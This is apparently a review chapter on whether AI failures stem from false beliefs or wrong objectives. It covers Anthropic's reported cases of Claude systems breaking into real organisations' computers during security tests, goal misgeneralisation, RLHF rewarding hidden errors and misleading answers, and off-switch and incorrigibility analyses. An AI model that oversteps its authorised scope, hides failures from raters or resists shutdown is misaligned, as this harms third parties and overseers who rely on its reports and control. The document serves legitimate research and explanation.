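### Did Anthropic's systems think their targets were simulated?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its AI systems had broken into the computers of three organisations during security tests. Testers had asked the systems to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which computers were off limits.

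In July, Anthropic said that the systems had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. If so, the main fault was in their world models, and the testers had helped cause it. In September, Anthropic revised this explanation after a closer study and reported a fourth incident, from January. It now thinks the systems' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they were reckless about possible harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the systems' beliefs based only on what they wrote. The explanation differed from one system to another.

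| System | Did it treat its targets as simulated? |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It said so repeatedly, despite strong evidence that they were real |
| Internal research system | Mostly yes, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, it recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No, it never called its surroundings simulated but assumed that the computers belonged to the exercise |

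Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised about 1 per cent as real during the incident. The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that its targets might be real, but its actions did not change significantly. It abandoned its original plan only when it was told outright in a message that the computer was on the live internet. A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain what it did.

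The internal research system's case comes closest to an honest mistake. The system tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. But it also interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue. It counted 31 per cent of what it found as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66 per cent. When researchers replayed the moment when it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time.

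Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission, because it could reach the company from the test network and the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In replays, it engaged with the real site 69 per cent of the time. With further evidence that the company was real, the rate was almost unchanged at 67 per cent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading of pages, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

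Stating a constraint once may not be enough. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the computers named in the task were in scope. The system stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier, although the reminder was still in its record.

Anthropic investigated its own systems and relied heavily on language models to classify the systems' output. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to examine the incidents separately. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the system to attack anything.

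In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer systems took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test does not show whether they would recognise a real target.

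## Is the fault in the partner's model or in its training objective?

Anthropic replayed its security incidents with extra facts inserted, which is a general way to tell a false belief from a wrong aim. Supplying a missing fact should change what a partner does if it did harm because it lacked that fact, but should make little difference if the harm came from what it was trying to achieve.

If the cook tells the kitchen assistant that the guest's pesto contains nuts, an assistant that had thought it was nut-free will put the jar back, but one rewarded only for speed will serve it anyway.

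The BASIS experiments show a nearly pure case of failure from missing knowledge. Correct information about the user generally helped the AI systems, while another user's information hurt them, so they were using the content and not just benefiting from a longer prompt.

The test can mislead if the tester picks the wrong fact. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Opus 4.7 hardly reacted to more evidence that the company was real, but it usually held back after a notice that access was not permitted. A tester who tried only the first fact might have blamed the system's aims alone. The fact should also concern the harm, not the chance of getting caught. If the assistant puts the pesto back only when it hears that the cook will check the jar, it may just be avoiding a penalty. The tester also needs many runs with the fact and many without, because if the assistant serves the pesto only half the time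 without the fact, one safe dinner after hearing it could be chance.

### A wrong aim learned from a correct objective

A system can learn the wrong aim even when its designers reward exactly the right thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

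The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In every training level, running right and getting the coin had earned the same points, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

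The same behaviour could also come from a false belief, if the agent wants the coin but thinks it is always at the end. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would predict, the agent's behaviour in training fits both a false belief and a wrong goal. But the agent can see the whole screen image, including the coin. A player who wanted the coin and was wrong only about its position would stop on seeing it, whereas the agent usually runs on. This is the best evidence CoinRun offers for telling the two explanations apart. It is good but not conclusive, since the network may fail to recognise a coin that isn't next to the end wall.

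Langosco and colleagues also wanted to exclude agents that have no goal. Under their formal definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable for a system pursuing some goal than for one following arbitrary rules. An agent that dies or gets stuck fails in capability instead.

In another of their games, an agent collected keys to open chests, and earned points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A kitchen assistant that had always worked in an understocked kitchen might similarly keep buying flour for a cook who already has plenty.

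Varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much better at pursuing the coin. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins wherever they were.

This remedy depends on the designer knowing which two goals the training has failed to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to reduce that dependence. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so if the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, ignoring it barely lowers the agent's score. The paper's method concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, such as those where it ignores the coin and loses the whole reward. In theory,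 an idealised version rules out goal misgeneralisation. Current versions reduced it in experiments but sometimes still failed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any rewards there.

Language models can also generalise in unintended ways. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related effect in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave on many other subjects.

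### Will better systems fail less, or fail more skilfully?

Most failures may well be errors of knowledge that will shrink as systems improve. Kalai and colleagues recall the trigram language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it and regularly produced ungrammatical sentences. Models that could use more of the preceding text largely solved this problem, though they were still trained to predict the next word. On this view, a partner that hands the cook flour when she wants salt likewise cannot yet represent her false belief, and a more capable partner will. Some apparent errors of aim may also come from poor knowledge. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an agent with fewer false beliefs about which targets it can reach is less likely to pursue the wrong ones.

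The opposing argument is that training often rewards the wrong thing, and better knowledge then makes matters worse. A more capable recommender will find more ways to sacrifice well-being for revenue if its objective leaves well-being out, and a language model whose training doesn't penalize wrong guesses will learn to make them more plausible. Langosco and colleagues argue that although an incompetent agent can cause accidents, a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Knowledge of people is especially risky when the objective is wrong, because a partner can use it to predict what its user will miss.

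Both cases assume that failures follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often they do. They had AI systems attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose a cook repeatedly asks three assistants how hot the oven should be, and the right answer is 200 degrees.

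| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 220 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 180 half the time, 220 half the time | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 200 half the time, 240 half the time | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |

The researchers call the last column "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. They adapted the formula to each kind of task.

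Variance accounted for a larger share of the systems' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were about as accurate but much less consistent in their errors. In one case, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and gave a different response almost every time.

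Larger Qwen3 systems made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A system can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, if bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance falls from 20 to 10, variance's share of the error rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

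The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps. If AI partners behave the same way, accumulated errors may make a long task fail even when they have understood the goal.

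Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number averaged, while bias stayed the same. A cook can average several answers about an oven temperature, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't go back and average several attempts.

These findings weaken the assumption that every harmful act reveals a stable aim, but they do not settle whether the fault lies in an assistant's knowledge or its objective. An assistant that always says 220 degrees may have a false belief about the recipe or an objective that rewards crisp crusts, and its bias is the same in both cases. Hägele and colleagues also think the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct. They worry that a poor objective will become the main source of error as more capable systems eliminate the others. Their paper therefore supports blaming flawed knowledge when tasks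 are well specified, but leaves open that the objective is at fault where designers struggle to write down what they want.

### The human model inside human ratings

Designers often struggle with this when they want a partner to be "helpful", so they ask people to rate its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the partner towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. To turn choices into scores, the standard method uses Boltzmann rationality:

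P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

Here G measures how good each output really is for the rater. The formula allows for random mistakes, but it assumes that raters see everything that matters and otherwise judge it correctly. These assumptions are a human model that belongs to the training method, not the partner. If that model is wrong, the partner can learn the wrong aim. Sycophancy can arise this way when raters prefer answers that agree with them.

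In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when raters see only part of what the partner did. In their model, a rater uses the available evidence to form a belief about what happened, then judges the output by that belief. Training that ignores the rater's limited view favours whatever looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install software called CUDA, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, try it and let any errors appear in the log, or try it and hide the errors. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

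Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 10, skipping it 0, a failure with visible errors −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user has to find the problem herself. Attempting it with errors visible is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. A rater who sees a silent log and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure values it at 0.2 × −6 = −1.2, so hiding errors seems worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4.

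| What the assistant does | Real value | Value to a trusting rater (suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time) | Value to a suspicious rater (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Tries and shows errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries and hides errors | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Raters who trust the assistant therefore teach it to hide its failures. With these numbers, honesty gets better ratings than hiding a failure only if raters suspect a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time.

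A rater's suspicion can also teach the assistant to act when it shouldn't. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. Trying it openly is then worth −2.6, so the assistant should skip it. But a rater who is 90 per cent suspicious values a silent log at −5.4, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, getting better ratings by making raters overestimate the result more. They call the second overjustification, sacrificing real value so that raters underestimate the result less. Their proof assumes that the rater always sees the same evidence when the same things happen. Under that assumption, if training on her ratings produces behaviour that is not truly the best, that behaviour must show at least one of these faults compared with any truly best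 behaviour that the training would reject.

Giving the assistant more information would not help, because it already knows that the installation failed, and only the rater doesn't. The assistant's objective is wrong because its designers were wrong about what raters can see, so the failure comes from both the designers' model of the raters and the assistant's objective.

The researchers then gave the training method a correct account of what the rater could see and believe. They tested it with simulated raters in four cases where standard training had not produced the best behaviour. It succeeded in three, although the researchers attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the ratings did not contain enough information to determine how much the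 rater would mind a hidden failure. Real raters would be harder to model, since their beliefs differ and they rarely think about everything a computer is doing.

### More convincing without being more correct

Raters can also miss an error when they see everything but are short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having small language models write programs and answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

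For the programming task, the researchers built the reward from a model of the raters. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. This rule's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements. The model of the raters was therefore fairly accurate, but a program can pass two simple tests and still be incorrect.

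For the questions, separate experiments used different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
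| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs hardly more correct. The language models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the outputs became more correct and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

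But these figures may not describe ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original study is now weak evidence of whether, or how strongly, standard training makes language models act on that incentive.

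### When stronger training on ratings lowers quality

The incentive can do harm even if ratings usually reflect quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which could be a sound answer, a mediocre one, and a rare, showy one that raters overvalue. Each rating is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent some feature that raters like but doesn't help the user.

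| Answer | Chance before training | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Showy | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average acceptability is 0.743. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(rating/λ), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. λ sets how strongly training holds the partner to its original behaviour, so a smaller λ pushes the partner harder towards highly rated answers.

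| λ | Chance of the showy answer | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | nearly 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps because it mainly replaces mediocre answers with sound ones. But the showy answer is rated slightly higher than the sound one, so strong enough training does harm by making the partner give the showy answer almost every time. A designer who checked the ratings before training would find that better answers tended to get higher ratings, because the showy answer was then too rare to affect the pattern much.

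A partner that knew exactly how acceptable each answer was would still learn to give the showy one, because training rewards answers only according to their ratings. If the raters stopped giving credit for the showy answer's irrelevant feature, that answer's rating would drop from 0.64 to 0.24. The same strong training would then favour the sound answer, and average acceptability would approach 0.9 instead of 0.4.

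## Do better models of people, and admitted uncertainty, prevent these failures?

Collins and colleagues propose that designers build explicit models of the task and the person instead of hoping that good ones emerge from training on huge amounts of text. The partner should then use Bayes' rule to reason about its own uncertainty, which they argue can address some of the failures by preventing overconfidence. CLIPS and WatChat are their main examples of programs built this way.

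### How CLIPS infers a shared plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) includes a test problem in which someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. The paper's AI assistant, CLIPS, assumes that she has a plan for both of them and is mentioning only part of it. The plan that best explains the plates and the request is to set the table for three, so the assistant should fetch three forks and three knives.

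The program gets there in four steps.

1. For each goal she might have, it works out a joint plan for her and the assistant. It uses Boltzmann rationality, so cheaper ways of reaching the goal are more likely.
2. It calculates how likely each plan makes the actions she has taken so far.
3. It estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say what she said. It assumes that she mentions a few important actions from the next part of the plan, and a language model estimates how likely she is to put them in those words.
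4. It combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals she might have.

Suppose a kitchen assistant thinks a cook is equally likely to be making pizza or bread. The cook turns the oven to its highest setting, which she does 80 per cent of the time for pizza and 40 per cent for bread. She also asks for "the tray", which she does 30 per cent of the time for pizza and 20 per cent for bread. Her action alone would raise the probability of pizza to 67 per cent, and her words alone to 60 per cent. Together they give pizza a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and bread 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the probability of pizza is 75 per cent.

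CLIPS ignores its own actions when it infers a person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had not moved yet might conclude that the person had chosen a goal she could reach without help.

The last step lets CLIPS help before the person's goal is certain. In one puzzle, a person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both of the gems she might want, so CLIPS unlocks that one.

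Tan and colleagues tested the program on 30 puzzles, in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only her actions, and with programs that followed the instruction literally, without considering her goal. On the puzzles, they also tested 100 people and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

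| | Puzzles: probability given to the true goal | Puzzles: share of chosen help that was right | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal programs | – | 58–65% | – | 64% |
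| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |

A random guess among four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V did little better than guessing. Plans from the word-only, action-only and literal programs took 26 to 68 per cent longer than those from CLIPS.

These results show that combining words and actions helps when the model of the person is right, but they provide less evidence about what happens when it is wrong. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, based on what they had seen people say. To measure the time saved, they paired each program with a simulated person who followed a joint plan to the true goal, much as CLIPS assumes people do. The true goal was always on the program's list, and the program checked every goal on it, which would take too long if there were many. CLIPS also assumes that people plan from the true state of the world, so it would misinterpret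 the actions of the cook who couldn't see the butter, and it cannot ask her a question.

### How WatChat finds a misconception

WatChat models false beliefs. In the programming language JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text, which surprises even experienced programmers. When a programmer asks why, WatChat looks for a misunderstanding of the language that would lead someone to expect a different result.

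In *WatChat*, Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that follows JavaScript's real rules and added 32 possible misconceptions that can each be switched on or off. This gives 2³², or more than four billion, ways a programmer might understand the language. When a result surprises a programmer, WatChat searches for the most likely understanding that would have led her to expect something else. If several fit equally well, it asks her what she expected. It then corrects only the misconceptions that caused her surprise. For the empty lists, it explains that the plus sign turns lists into text before joining them.

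The researchers compared WatChat with 25 people and GPT-4 on 11 questions about JavaScript and Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Four of the researchers checked the explanations.

| | Explanations with a false claim | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| WatChat | 0% | 297 |
| People | 6% | 272 |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 1,343 |

WatChat builds its explanations from the real rules and so can hardly state a false one, which makes its count of zero false explanations less impressive. Its choice of what to explain is better evidence that modeling the programmer helps. In one pair of questions, the program was the same but the programmer expected a different result in each. People and WatChat explained a different misconception each time, while GPT-4 tended to give the same explanation for both.

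Nobody had yet tested whether WatChat's explanations cleared up anyone's confusion. WatChat's list of misconceptions was also incomplete. On one question about Git, people's explanations covered three points on average and WatChat's covered two. The researchers found two of the gaps by reading what people had written, and fixed each in about ten minutes. An explicit model is easy to repair once someone notices a gap, but a partner used by strangers may have gaps that nobody notices.

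### Learning about people from data

The alternative is to learn how people behave from a large amount of data, so that nobody has to list people's goals and misconceptions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. Thomas Griffiths co-wrote both this paper and the one by Collins and colleagues, so the two approaches do not belong to rival camps.

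This kind of training addresses a fault described earlier, that language models expected people to choose more rationally than they do. It also worked in Yu and colleagues' grid game, where a network learned from recorded moves to predict what new players would do.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well and that its internal activity appears to become more like human patterns during training. But it raises several theoretical concerns. Centaur's creators present it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind and treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works in some ways as people do, but good predictions alone cannot establish that.

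An AI partner needs to understand the reasons behind people's behaviour, as the example of the cook with the misplaced salt showed, but it doesn't need a unified theory of the mind. Experimenters also usually tell participants their task and options, while a cook chooses her own task and may overlook many of her options. Success in the laboratory therefore doesn't show how well a partner would understand her in her kitchen.

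The BASIS tests showed that recent language models can partly make up for this when asked to think about the user first. The comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-4V are too old to show that explicit models would still do better. CLIPS depends on a language model to interpret what people say, so the more promising question is how to combine the two approaches.

### Why an uncertain partner may defer

Any model of people will be partly wrong, so the second half of the remedy is for the AI partner to allow for its model's errors.

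In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person's reward function determines both her score and a robot's, but only she knows the function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that the robot is uncertain about its reward function and learns about it by interacting with the person. The robot therefore has a reason to watch her and accept corrections, and she has a reason to teach it. CLIPS is a simplified version of this game.

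Teaching matters because ordinary behaviour can leave the goal unclear. Suppose a cook making bread always starts with flour, while a cook making pizza is equally likely to start with flour, tomatoes or cheese. If a cook takes flour and her partner initially thought the two goals equally likely, the probability of bread rises to only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75 per cent, even if she never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a ceiling exists whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. A cook who knows her partner is watching can raise the probability above this ceiling by taking out the loaf tin first.

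The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that can take an action without oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other choices, because the person allows every good action and stops every bad one.

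Real people make mistakes. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to throw out a box of leftovers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if nobody wants them and −20 if the cook is saving them for a guest. The true chance that nobody wants them is 0.6, and the cook, when asked, gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time.

Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Deferring: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

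Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant should defer. But suppose it wrongly believes the chance is 0.95. It then values acting at 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and deferring at 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4, so it throws out the leftovers without asking. On average, this leaves the cook 5.2 worse off than deferring would.

If the assistant defers to her, she sometimes blocks a good action but usually stops a bad one. With these numbers, the assistant acts alone once its confidence passes 89 per cent. It can also go wrong by underestimating her.

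| What the assistant believes | Value of acting | Value of deferring | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that nobody wants the leftovers; cook errs 20% of the time | −2 | 3.2 | Defers |
| 95% chance; cook errs 20% of the time | 8.5 | 7.4 | Acts |
| 80% chance; cook errs 20% of the time | 4 | 5.6 | Defers |
| 80% chance; cook errs 40% of the time | 4 | 3.2 | Acts |

In the last row, the assistant could be right about the leftovers and still act when it shouldn't, because it thinks the cook makes twice as many mistakes as she does.

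*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, since the assistant that was 95 per cent sure had some uncertainty but too little.

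### When the truth is not among the possibilities

An AI partner can be uncertain among several possibilities and still have left out the right one. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this can remove the partner's reason to obey a shutdown command. The command influences the partner because it provides information about which actions are valuable. Carey constructs cases where a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions means the command no longer gives the partner a reason to stop.

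Suppose the assistant considers that the cook might care about tidiness, freshness or saving money, but not that she might be saving food for someone else. It is unsure which matters most to her, but throwing out the old box is worth +10 in every case, so it sees no chance of harm. It values acting at 10 and deferring at 8. If she objects, it assumes this is one of the 20 per cent of cases in which she is wrong.

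The difference from ordinary overconfidence shows up when she keeps objecting. This table assumes that each objection is an independent judgement.

| Objections so far | Chance of harm, starting at 5% | Chance of harm, starting at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 46% | 0% |
| 3 | 77% | 0% |

An assistant that starts at 5 per cent would act without asking, but would defer after a single objection. The other assistant never learns, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

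*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that modifies itself could end up in the same position. If it discards concepts that don't help it score well, such as consent, later corrections about consent look like noise to it. The paper presents this as a theoretical danger, illustrated with some experiments, and does not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

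Designers can try to include a possibility that stands for "something I haven't thought of". Fisac and colleagues' drone did something similar when it relied less on its model of a person after the person moved in surprising ways. This works if the AI partner's predictions visibly fail and it has time to react.

Carey instead recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience might depend on one small, carefully checked piece of software rather than on the whole set of possible goals and their probabilities. The assistant would then stop because the cook told it to, whether or not it thought she was right. Carey also describes difficulties with simple versions of this idea.

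### Telling a language model what it does not know

A language model doesn't usually have a list of goals and probabilities that a designer can widen. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tries to widen the model's picture of the user with a written prompt. Its Severance Schema has six headings for the user's body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Each is marked unknown until the system has information to put there. The prompt tells the system to mention briefly what is unknown and ask whether it matters.

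The researchers wrote profiles of ten imaginary people and 30 requests for advice, and gave them to five language models. They tried each model with and without the schema, and with and without a short summary of the person, which they call memory. GPT-5.2 judged the answers against the full profile. The table shows averages across the five models.

| | No schema | Schema | Memory | Schema and memory |
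|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 14.3% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Sycophancy | 15.5% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| False or invented details about the person | 0.3% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Unknown facts mentioned per answer | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

With memory, the models gave more useful and less harmful advice, but they also invented more about the person and mentioned fewer of the things they didn't know. In one example, a 28-year-old woman who sometimes felt tightness in her chest wanted to train for a marathon. With memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended the training as a way to relieve stress. With both memory and the schema, it raised the chest tightness before suggesting a plan.

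The benefits varied between models. Without memory, harmful advice from Qwen3 fell only from 14.3 to 10.3 per cent, and sycophancy in Gemma fell from 18.0 to 9.3 per cent. These results don't quite support Litvak and Liu's claim that the schema cut both problems by more than half in all five models.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the six headings, because the schema prompt also tells the system to put the person's long-term wellbeing first, and the ordinary prompt doesn't. When the researchers replaced the headings with labels such as "slot 1", Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned almost as many unknown facts as with the full schema, 5.6 per answer compared with 5.8. Harmful advice rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent, or from about one answer in 300 to five. Chance could explain that rise, since the same model's rate without the schema was 4.7 per cent in the main experiment and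 2.3 per cent in this one.

The test also favours the schema because the researchers sorted the facts that mattered for each request under the schema's own six headings. Two people checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with 97 per cent of them, but the sample covered only personalisation and unknown facts, not harm.

Asking questions makes the first answer slightly less useful. The researchers supplied answers to Claude Sonnet 4's questions and let it respond again. Usefulness rose from 3.57 to 3.67 with the schema and memory, but fell from 3.72 to 3.61 with memory alone. A real user might ignore the questions or not know the answers. Litvak and Liu also warn that a company could use the headings as a checklist for collecting personal information, and they recommend asking for the user's consent.

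### Limiting harm without a model of the person

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that counts occurrences of a particular kind of harm and adjusts the AI partner to keep it rare, without trying to predict the person.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has either flu or pneumonia. Her AI partner replies with its own list of possible diagnoses, and they may go back and forth several times. If the patient has pneumonia and the partner's list leaves it out, the partner may talk the doctor out of a correct answer, which the researchers call counterfactual harm. They also count cases in which the doctor's last list misses the right diagnosis and the partner fails to supply it. Users can define both kinds of error differently.

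A number τ controls the first kind of error. The partner keeps an answer from the doctor's list if it gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − τ. After each patient, once the true diagnosis is known, the method updates τ:

new τ = old τ + η × (harm − ε)

Here harm is 1 if the partner left out a correct answer that the doctor had and 0 otherwise, ε is the rate of harm she is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. τ cannot fall below zero. If ε is 5 per cent and η is 0.1, each harm raises τ by 0.095 and each patient without harm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when harm occurs once in 20 patients. A second number works in the same way and controls which answers the partner adds to hers.

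After T patients, the share of cases with harm is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

With these numbers, the limit is 16 per cent after 100 patients and 6.1 per cent after 1,000. It holds however the doctor behaves and however bad the partner's probabilities are. This is because each harm raises τ, and once τ reaches 1 the partner keeps everything on the doctor's list, so it can't do this kind of harm until τ falls again.

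The researchers tested the method on simulated diagnoses, with one language model playing the doctor, and on 50 real people. In each of 20 rounds, a person saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. An AI partner that had seen a blurrier version then suggested its own list, and the person could revise their guess. The error rates settled close to their targets.

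In one version, people who had the right number in their range abandoned it 5.1 per cent of the time when the partner's list included it and 35.3 per cent of the time when the list left it out. In another, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8 per cent of the time when the partner supplied it and 6.4 per cent when it didn't. The pictures that misled the partner may also have been harder for people, so the partner's list may not explain the whole difference. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random, and people abandoned correct answers more often with the version that allowed more harm.

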